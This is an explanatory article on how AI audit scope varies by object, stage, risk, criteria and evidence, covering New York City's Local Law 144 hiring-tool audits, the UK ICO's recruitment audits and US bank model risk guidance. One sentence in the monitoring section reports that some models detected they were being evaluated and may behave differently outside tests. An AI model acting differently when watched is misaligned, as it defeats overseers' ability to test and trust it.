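# How the scope of an AI audit changes with sector, use, stage and risk

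## What the scope of an AI audit consists of

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a report to someone who relies on the result, such as a regulator, a customer, a board of directors or the public. AI auditing is new, but its practitioners have borrowed from financial auditing and workplace safety auditing. Britain began requiring company directors to give investors audited accounts in 1844, and workplace safety audits date back to the Industrial Revolution.

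The scope of an audit is what it covers. Two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same hiring tool if one examines the software and the other examines the hiring process that uses it.

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, says that any audit needs a subject, an independent auditor and a baseline. The subject can be a person, an organisation, a technical system or some mixture. The auditor must be operationally independent of the people under audit, even if both work for the same company. The baseline against which the auditor judges the subject must be set beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that the judgement must rest on evidence. Independence comes in degrees. A company's own audit team can do useful work, but outsiders seldom trust it, partly because companies rarely publish what such teams find. A third-party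 audit is done by a body independent of both the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

Several other checks are called audits or confused with them. In a benchmark evaluation, someone runs a model on a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. The evaluator doesn't have to set a passing score in advance, and may be the person who built the model. An impact assessment is an organisation's own forecast of how a system will affect people, usually made before the system is used. A certificate is a formal statement that something meets a standard. An audit may be the basis for a certificate, but many audits end with a list of faults and no certificate.

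Researchers use the word "audit" loosely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that deal with system integration, and kept 58. System integration means how a system's parts, its users and other systems work together, and their motivating example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They took three conditions for a proper audit from aerospace practice: an independent outside auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard or certification scheme, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault, so that a suspected fault in the whole system is tested on the whole system. All 58 documents met the last condition, which was required for inclusion. But nearly three quarters take an internal approach, fewer than 5% refer to an established standard, and about two thirds propose a method without applying it.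 Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work is closer to evaluation than to auditing.

### Six decisions and one hiring tool

Whoever commissions or mandates an audit settles its scope through six decisions:

- Coverage: which systems or organisations must undergo an audit at all.
- Object: what the auditor examines, from a single model to a whole organisation.
- Stage: when the auditor looks, before release or during use.
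- Risk: which harms the auditor looks for.
- Criteria: the law, standard, threshold or promise that separates a pass from a fail.
- Evidence: what the auditor may see.

An invented example shows how much depends on each part of an audit's scope. A developer sells a CV-screening tool to a warehouse company, where 500 men and 500 women apply for supervisor jobs. The company has turned on a filter that rejects anyone with more than a year out of work, which removes 50 men and 150 women before the model scores anyone. The model scores the remaining applicants and shortlists 200 men and 150 women. Recruiters read the shortlist and invite 50 men and 25 women to interview.

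### The object, from the model outward

If the object of the audit is the model, the auditor looks only at the people the model scored, and finds that it shortlisted 44% of the men and 43% of the women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.96, so there is little to report. The auditor does not see the filter's effect, because the people it removed never reached the model.

If the object of the audit is the system built around the model, including its filter, settings and interface, the auditor counts all 1,000 applicants. Of these, 40% of the men and 30% of the women are shortlisted, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls to 0.75. The auditor finds the filter but does not learn what the recruiters do with the shortlist.

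An auditor who examines the whole decision process, including the people involved, counts interviews and finds that 10% of the men and 5% of the women got one, a ratio of 0.5. The recruiters widened a gap that the filter had opened. The figures do not show who ordered the filter, whether anyone checked its effect, or whether the same thing will happen with next year's version.

Those questions concern the organisation, the widest of the four objects. An auditor of the organisation reads procedures, interviews managers and asks where complaints go. A company with orderly records can pass this kind of audit while its hiring process halves women's chances, and Mökander warns that safety auditing can turn into box-ticking. He distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which test what a system does, from process-oriented audits, which examine how an organisation builds and manages it. Testing can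 reveal a fault without its cause, and reading procedures can reveal an actual or likely cause without showing that it harmed anyone. The hiring example supports Mökander's view that auditors should combine the two approaches.

Most published tools have a narrow scope. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and similar qualities from 257 computing papers, and sorted them by the part of the system each one tests. Of these, 57.3% test the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the user's interaction with the output and 16.2% the data, with some measures counted more than once. Davis and colleagues cite a figure from this work of only 3% for the full system. Even 3% overstates the coverage, since most of the full-system measures concern energy use and the like. Allocative harm is the loss of jobs, loans or other opportunities,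 and is the kind of harm a CV-screening tool threatens. Of the measures for it, 83.8% test the model and 7.1% test how people use its output. These figures cover measures that researchers had published by about 2023, and practising auditors may do better. But an auditor who uses an existing measure will most likely choose one that gives the reassuring 0.96.

The documents in Davis and colleagues' integration review extend the scope of an audit to faults between parts, which auditors look for in three places. The first is inside a single system, as when patient records pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model. The second is between a system and its surroundings, for instance in how physicians use a tool's recommendations in triage. The third is between two AI systems, such as a language model that summarises records for a separate model that predicts risk. Audits of this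 third kind are scarce, and the auditors usually check each system separately, because the developer of the first and the user of the second rarely work together. The reviewers also single out an audit of melanoma-detection systems in which the auditors still measured only the model's sensitivity and similar figures.

Healthcare is the most common application, with 34.5% of the 58 documents, followed by hiring with 12.1%. Transport, finance, public services, and news and social media have 5.2% each, and 31.0% of the documents are not tied to any application. The reviewers attribute healthcare's lead to its low tolerance for failure. They ran their searches in November 2024, so the figures don't cover audits published since.

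### Criteria and evidence

The system that produced the earlier shortlist of 200 men and 150 women can pass or fail on the same data, depending on the criterion. If women's shortlisting rate must be at least 0.8 of men's, the system fails, because the ratio is 0.75. If shortlisted men and women must instead be equally likely to be qualified, and a close reading finds that 120 of the men and 90 of the women are, the system passes, because that is 60% of each group.

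A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk regardless of race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) conclude in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditors can disagree indefinitely over the same figures unless a criterion is chosen first.

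Mökander sorts audit criteria into three kinds. The baseline is a specification for something like accuracy or robustness in a technical audit, a statute or regulation in a legal audit, and a set of voluntary principles, often the company's own, in an ethics-based audit. The three overlap, because a legal auditor usually needs technical tests to prove anything, but they can turn up different faults. If the warehouse company has publicly promised that a person looks at every rejection, an ethics-based auditor will find that the company broke this promise 200 times by using the filter, whatever the ratio between men and women.

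What an auditor can find depends on the evidence available. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access that different auditors typically get. Internal teams have white-box access to the model's internals, the training data and the code. Third-party auditors tend to have grey-box access, which covers documents and tests under controlled conditions. Outside researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only send inputs and observe outputs.

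Black-box testing has a well-known precedent in a 2004 experiment that Mökander describes. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. An auditor who tried this on the CV-screening tool, changing only a man's name to a woman's, might find nothing wrong with the shortlist, because the filter does not read names. Changing the employment dates would show the effect of a career gap, but not whether the filter or the model caused it. The auditor could learn that from the system's logs, but would need internal documents or interviews to find out who asked for the filter and why.

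What auditors can access often settles the other questions of scope by default. Davis and colleagues report that the auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, examined only one product because they could not access the rest. Only about a quarter of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed discuss the direct involvement of outside vendors, although an integrated system commonly contains parts that no single company controls.

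### From data collection to monitoring in use

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written at the audit firm Eticas, tags each risk with the stage where it arises or where auditors can best assess it: data collection and preparation, training and tuning, or deployment and monitoring. It assigns worse outcomes for protected groups only to deployment and monitoring. This is a little strict, because the developer of the CV-screening tool can compare men and women on test CVs before selling it, and an auditor can check that comparison. But an audit at the development stage would have produced a result near 0.96, since the customer switched on the filter afterwards.

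*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists reasons why tests before release are not enough and systems should be examined again once in use. Laboratory conditions leave out the variety of real use. Many models give different answers to the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests. The report divides monitoring into six categories, which Vadlamani and colleagues turn, with small changes, into six kinds of post-deployment audit. The questions about the hiring tool are invented.

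| Kind of audit | What the auditor checks | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the system still performs as intended | Does it still pick out qualified people now that different people apply? |
| Operational | Data pipelines, logging and reliability of service | Do CVs in a new file format arrive complete? |
| Human-AI interaction | How people understand, trust and act on outputs | Do recruiters ever read past the top of the list? |
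| Safety and security | Resistance to misuse, manipulation and attack | Can applicants raise their scores with hidden text? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, rules and company policy | Does a person really look at every rejection? |
| Large-scale impact | Effects across populations and institutions | Do the same people get rejected by every employer that uses the tool? |

A deployer who watches a dashboard is gathering evidence, but an audit also requires someone independent to judge that evidence against criteria. The six kinds of monitoring face different obstacles. Experts at NIST's workshops mostly knew what to monitor for functional performance but were unsure how, while for compliance they were unsure what to monitor.

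Late findings are also awkward to act on. A developer can retrain a model before release, but Vadlamani and colleagues point out that once the model is in use, the developer has to correct it quickly, without time for full retraining, while people go on relying on it.

### Which systems need an audit at all

In practice, someone has to settle coverage before anybody examines anything. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed how organisations decide which systems their AI rules apply to, and found three approaches. They judged each by whether it identifies the right systems, whether a non-expert can apply it, and whether it will last as the technology changes.

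The Switch is a yes-or-no definition. The engineering association IEEE, for example, defines an AI system by its autonomy and its ability to adapt. A Switch is easy to remember and quick to apply, but it draws a sharp line across a continuous spectrum, so it tends to include too much or too little. The filter in the hiring tool is a fixed rule that does not adapt. If the warehouse company applies the IEEE's definition to each part of its software separately, it will audit the model but leave out the filter, even though the filter did the damage.

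With the Ladder, the rule-maker sorts systems into tiers by how likely and how severe the harm is. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five tiers in 2018, running from no special measures to a complete or partial ban, with duties such as prior approval in between. The Ladder's strength is that it classifies systems by use, so the same software can be in a low tier when it sorts holiday photographs and a high tier when it sorts job applicants, and new technology does not make the tiers obsolete. But someone has to assess the risk up front, and that person often has a reason to rate it low. Mökander and colleagues mention executives under pressure to cut costs and project managers who would rather handle a problem locally than report it upwards.

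The Matrix classifies AI systems along several dimensions at once. The OECD's version has four: the context of use, the data and input, the model, and the task and output. Using several dimensions avoids some crude mistakes, such as treating a hospital's time-tracking software as critical just because it is used in a critical sector. A Matrix also helps identify remedies, because it records where in the system a problem is likely to lie. But using it takes a lot of staff time, its dimensions affect one another, and its categories quickly become outdated. Mökander and colleagues doubt that it helps much in deciding what is covered.

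That doubt seems right, because a coverage rule defeats its purpose if applying it takes half as much work as an audit. But the approaches are easy to combine, since a Switch is a Ladder with two rungs and a Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension. A broad Switch can bring systems into scope, a Ladder can set how deep the audit goes, and the detail of a Matrix can help the auditor plan the work.

### Looking for rights violations or for danger

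The choice of risk affects the other five decisions. Under the Eticas taxonomy, an audit of a CV-screening tool checks bias, privacy, governance and transparency. For a self-driving car, Galdon Clavell and colleagues add reliability, security and the risks of autonomous action. The list is longer because of the difference between fundamental rights and safety. Fundamental rights are legally protected interests such as equal treatment, privacy, due process and free expression. Safety is freedom from physical injury, death or large-scale damage caused by a system's failure or misuse.

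Rights violations and safety failures differ in who they harm. A rights violation wrongs a particular person or the members of a group, and it can happen while the system does exactly what its owner wants, as the warehouse company's filter may. A safety failure can injure anyone nearby, including a pedestrian who never chose to deal with the car.

Measurement also differs. An auditor of equal treatment compares groups, while a safety auditor counts failures and weighs how bad each could be. For privacy or due process, the question is often yes or no, such as whether data leaked or whether a person got a hearing. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that fairness has numerical definitions, some of them written into regulation, whereas much safety research still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". A safety auditor may therefore have to set the criteria before starting. Safety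 audits also tend to examine more of the system. Rismani and colleagues follow safety engineers in treating safety as a property of the whole system, which can fail even when every component works as designed.

Whether an average is useful evidence in an audit depends on the harm. An audit for discrimination relies mainly on averages for each group, because an overall figure, such as 35% of all applicants being shortlisted, doesn't show whether any group fared worse. For privacy, averages can mislead by hiding the worst result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues discuss published tests of whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, would reveal email addresses placed in its context. It revealed none when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, but the rate was 51% after one example and 84% after three. The mean of the three figures, 45%, matches none of the conditions and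 hides how sharply the rate rose. Eticas therefore grades on the worst result, and adds that in some regulated settings a single leak may be serious whatever the rate. The severity thresholds are the firm's own first attempt, but the same reasoning applies to safety. An average fairly summarises frequent, minor faults, but thousands of uneventful days are little evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, so the auditor has to look for the worst case.

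Safety and rights concerns overlap when a system works less well for some people than for others. If a diagnostic model misses more tumours in one ethnic group, patients go untreated, which is a safety failure, and the group gets worse care, which is a failure of equal treatment. Rismani and colleagues class this as quality-of-service harm, and only 53 of their 791 measures address it. A safety auditor who checked only the overall detection rate could miss the difference between groups, and a rights auditor who checked only for equality would pass a model that missed tumours equally often in everyone.

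## New York City's bias audit of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Cornell University. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The audit covers only one fundamental right, equal treatment, and only with respect to sex and race or ethnicity.

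### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation about a person. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, spelled out those words in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts if the employer does any of the following:

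- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

Oddly, under the second test, giving the tool's score more weight can remove the need for an audit. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and experience 30% each needs an audit. If it gives the score and the interview 50% each, it no longer needs one, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical models and only one may fall under the law.

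The law also does not cover software whose criteria a person set by hand, because it applies only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their relative importance. The warehouse company's career-gap filter would therefore not need its own audit.

The law applies to software screening at any point in the hiring process, even if people make the final choice. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so an employer doesn't need an audit to use the same software to search a résumé bank and decide whom to invite to apply.

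### Who commissions the audit, and from what data

The employer is responsible for the audit, although most employers that use these tools lease them from a vendor. The vendor may hire the auditor and share the results with its customers, but the employer breaks the law if nobody arranges an audit. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and can't have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors.

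Auditors normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's results for real applicants. They may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines as data that isn't historical. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer that needs a new audit and has three years of ample records may use those records, alone or pooled with other employers', but may not use test data.

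An employer's first audit takes place before the employer has used the tool, so the auditor has to rely on test data or on other employers' experience. Later audits cover the tool in use. The employer must stop using the tool once the latest audit is more than a year old.

In June 2023 guidance, New York City told employers that it had set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, but it ruled out using software to guess an applicant's sex or race. The law gives the auditor no right to see the model, its code or its training data, and Wright and colleagues note that neither employers nor their auditors typically have direct access to them. An audit needs at least a table of applicants, their demographic groups and the tool's results for them.

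The employer must post the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but this law does not require the employer to offer one.

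### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

*selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied*

*impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group*

Other tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample and uses a scoring rate in place of the selection rate:

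*scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group with a score*

The auditor makes these comparisons between men and women, between seven categories of race and ethnicity, and between the fourteen combinations of the two. A sample table in the rule shows why the combinations matter. Women's ratio is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. That ratio is based on only 17 women, seven of whom advanced. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

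Because of such swings, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify the omission and publish the group's size and rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

The audit's result also depends on the denominator. The rule lets auditors divide by the total number of applicants, which would show the filter's effect in the warehouse example.

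Employers and researchers usually judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on employee selection. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove illegal discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is higher.

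Local Law 144 sets no threshold. Another of DCWP's example tables, for an invented tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination law. New York's bias audit therefore requires a measurement but lacks the baseline of an audit in the strict sense, so readers must judge the result for themselves.

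### What the median test misses

A scoring tool treats two groups alike only if equal shares of each would clear every cut-off the employer might choose. The median test compares the groups at only one cut-off, the score that half the applicants clear. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show how much of the difference between groups this test can miss. They work at Holistic AI, a firm that performs bias audits.

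In one example, both groups have an average score of 50, but one group's scores cluster around the average while the other's are more spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 and 15, the groups are equally large, and the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. About 19.5% of the spread-out group would get an interview, compared with 0.5% of the clustered group, a ratio of about 0.03.

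The results were less dramatic with real data. Filippi and colleagues obtained the scores of 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100 to advance candidates. They compared groups by gender and by ethnicity for each model, which made 20 tests. In 16 of them, using the median as the cut-off led to the same conclusion under the four-fifths rule as using the company's real cut-off. In three, the ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. For example, one model gave candidates of two or more ethnicities a ratio of 0.75 at the real cut-off but 0.85 at the median. In the remaining test, using the median produced a false alarm, because the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off.

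The median test is therefore a reasonable guide when an employer advances about half of its applicants, but it can be a very poor one when the employer advances only a few. It is still better than DCWP's first proposal, which compared average scores and missed more. Filippi and colleagues prefer using the employer's actual cut-off where the auditor knows it, and otherwise suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs. Using the actual cut-off is harder with pooled records, because employers using the same tool choose different cut-offs.

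### From the shortlist to the interview

Even a perfect measurement of the tool would leave out what people do with its output. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. The tool draws up a shortlist, and recruiters choose whom to interview from it.

| Step | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool shortlists applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 0.85 |
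| Recruiters choose from the shortlist | 120 of 400 (30%) | 68 of 340 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Whole process | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 0.57 |

Two auditors can both calculate correctly and reach opposite results under the four-fifths rule, because the tool passes with a ratio of 0.85 while the whole process fails with a ratio of 0.57.

The ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios for its steps, so a process can fail even when every step passes. If the recruiters' own ratio had been 0.90, the overall ratio would still have been about 0.77. Recruiters can also make up for a skewed shortlist, so that the group they interview looks fair even though the tool is faulty.

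Local Law 144 calls for the first calculation, because the statute concerns the tool's disparate impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, likewise take the selection rate to mean the rate at which the tool automatically advances people. However, one example in DCWP's rule mentions women "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT" (an automated employment decision tool), which could be read broadly to include recruiters' choices.

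### Age, disability and job performance

The required calculations leave out age, disability and pregnancy, all of which have long been grounds for discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues mention that the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A bias audit under Local Law 144 could have missed this because it doesn't have to cover age.

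Auditors don't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would get impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and to the best applicants. The law sets a minimum, so auditors may test more, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every published audit covered only the required groups.

### Which employers publish an audit

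In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant work.

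The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also described employers giving up the tools altogether.

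Employers with bad audit results have a reason not to publish them. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, which sets the 0.8 threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

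Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits that 31 organisations had published by November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

The bigger problem was that 83% of these audits included applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Missing data can change an impact ratio substantially. Suppose the tool that shortlisted 340 of 1,000 women had also assessed 100 people of unknown sex, who were in fact all women. If none of them advanced, the women's rate would fall to 340 out of 1,100, or 31%. Their impact ratio would then fall from 0.85 to 0.77, whereas it would rise to 1 if all 100 advanced.

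Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they concede is unlikely. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in sex and race, the figure is 28%, which still casts doubt on many of the reassuring results.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement, not of the hiring tools or the employers. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller's office judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also placed test calls to report problems with hiring tools, and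 75% of the calls did not reach the right office.

Enforcement depends on complaints, so the misrouted calls matter. The Comptroller also wrote in his newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that DCWP struggled to spot violations where employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants who don't know that a tool screened them are unlikely to complain about it. The gap between one and 17 suggests that, whatever the faults of the law's definition, DCWP also missed violations it could have found by looking harder.

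DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The bias audit itself appears unchanged. In July 2026, DCWP's official page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the version that took effect in July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) uses Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool, but only to order a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. In an August overview of laws on AI in employment, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still reported the Comptroller's audit as the news from New York.

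### The British audits of recruitment suppliers

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), chose a very different scope for its audits of recruitment tools. Between August 2023 and May 2024, it audited companies that develop or supply AI for finding, screening and selecting candidates, all of which took part voluntarily. The criteria came from UK data protection law. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) lists ten areas that the auditors examined at every company, including security, contracts, transparency, training data, human review, and accuracy and bias. The auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed technical and compliance staff. The ICO left out tools that use generative AI or biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

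The ICO's auditors found problems that an impact ratio would not reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some suppliers had copied millions of people's profiles from job sites and social media, usually without the candidates' knowledge. One company promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted that period whenever a profile changed, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test because it considered the tool "at least better than random". The ICO accepted that this tool gave only rough grades, which recruiters could correct, but warned that this standard would usually be too low for a tool that made decisions alone.

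Several suppliers checked for bias by guessing candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO objected that the guesses were too inaccurate for checking bias and that suppliers often made them without a lawful basis. New York's ban on inferred data avoids these problems, but auditors there have to work with incomplete records.

The ICO made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. It later checked on the companies with the most serious outstanding risks and confirmed that they had begun to act. But its public report doesn't name the companies or give results for each tool, so it can't help job seekers compare employers or help employers choose a supplier.

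In March 2026 the ICO followed up its work on suppliers with *Recruitment rewired*, which looked at employers. More than 30 employers voluntarily described their practices, in what the ICO says was not an audit. It concluded that many of them were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. That finding matters for New York, where an employer can avoid the audit by giving the tool's output no more weight than a person's judgement, because a person who merely approves the tool's recommendations is leaving the decision to the tool.

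At the same time, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance for automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* explains that a new statute had loosened the British rules. They had generally banned such decisions, with some exceptions, and the statute replaced that ban with a right to challenge decisions.

### Is a narrow audit worth having?

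New York's approach has advantages over the ICO's. It is cheap, since the auditor needs only a table of outcomes and one audit can serve many employers. It does not require the vendor to reveal trade secrets. Its results can also be compared and combined, unlike the ICO's findings, because every auditor has to calculate the same ratios. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset and expose the audits' weaknesses only because the law had forced employers to publish numbers.

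The fixed formula has left plenty of room to fudge results, even though it spares auditors from deciding whether a company's procedures are "adequate". An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the published audits contained one that did, generally because the auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Some audits relied on test data with randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats real applicants. Records pooled across employers may include little or no data from the employer that posts the audit.

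The main objection is that people overestimate what the audit shows. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that declared that tools had passed even when it lacked data on the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An applicant who sees such a claim could easily believe that the whole hiring process is fair.

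This objection applies more to what the city chose to audit than to the simple arithmetic. An employer that knows whom its tool shortlisted usually knows whom it interviewed, so an auditor could calculate the 0.57 as well as the 0.85 by adding a column to the same table. Employers would lose some ability to pool their data, because recruiters at one company reveal little about recruiters at another. Small employers might also have too few interviews for a reliable figure, but large employers don't have that excuse. A wider audit would still reach only the employers that admit they need one, so the city would also have to stop letting employers avoid the audit by changing how much weight they say they give to a score.

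## Model audits in banks and insurers

New York City requires bias audits to protect job applicants, whereas banks check their models mainly to protect themselves. If a credit model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank lends to people who can't repay and loses money. Banks call their efforts to prevent such losses model risk management.

In the United States, the main guide to this work is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models. Wrongly refusing a customer a loan therefore counts as model risk only if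 it costs the bank money, such as lost interest or the expense of a lawsuit.

### From the inventory to internal audit

A bank usually starts with an inventory of the models it is building or using, with enough information about each to judge its risks. Staff then rank the models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, and staff can often measure it by the size of a loan portfolio. A model also ranks higher if its purpose is to help the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk. A model that decides who gets a mortgage will be near the top of the list, and one that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch will be near the bottom. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on the list and watch for changes that would make it material.

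The bank must also consider its models together. If its mortgage model and its capital model rely on the same forecast of house prices, an error in that forecast will distort the results of both.

Validation is the test of an individual model. The agencies want people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. They don't insist on a separate validation department, because in their view the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart. Validation has three parts:

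- Conceptual soundness: the validator examines the design, the data and the developers' own tests, and asks why they made the choices they did. If a model has no clear theory behind it, as with much machine learning, the validator can compare it with another model or use tools that estimate which inputs drive its output.
- Outcomes analysis: the validator compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild it.
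- Ongoing monitoring: the bank repeats such checks while the model is in use, because its customers, its products and the economy change.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model earlier, but should then limit its use or watch it more closely. Validators typically see far more than New York's bias auditors, who may get only a table of results. They may see less when the bank buys a model, because the vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. The bank should still learn what it can about the design and compare the model's output with real outcomes.

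Internal auditors then check whether the bank's whole system for managing models works. They might check whether the inventory is complete or whether anyone acted on the validators' findings, but they don't repeat the validation. In Mökander's terms, validation is a technology-oriented audit and internal audit is a process-oriented one. A bank can do both with its own staff, so neither is normally a third-party audit. The bank also sets the thresholds for acceptable performance.

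### What the regulators changed in 2026

SR 26-2 applies to fewer systems than SR 11-7 did. It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. The new one also explicitly excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

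The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but smaller banks may also need it if they rely on many complex models or do business that community banks usually don't. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the change.

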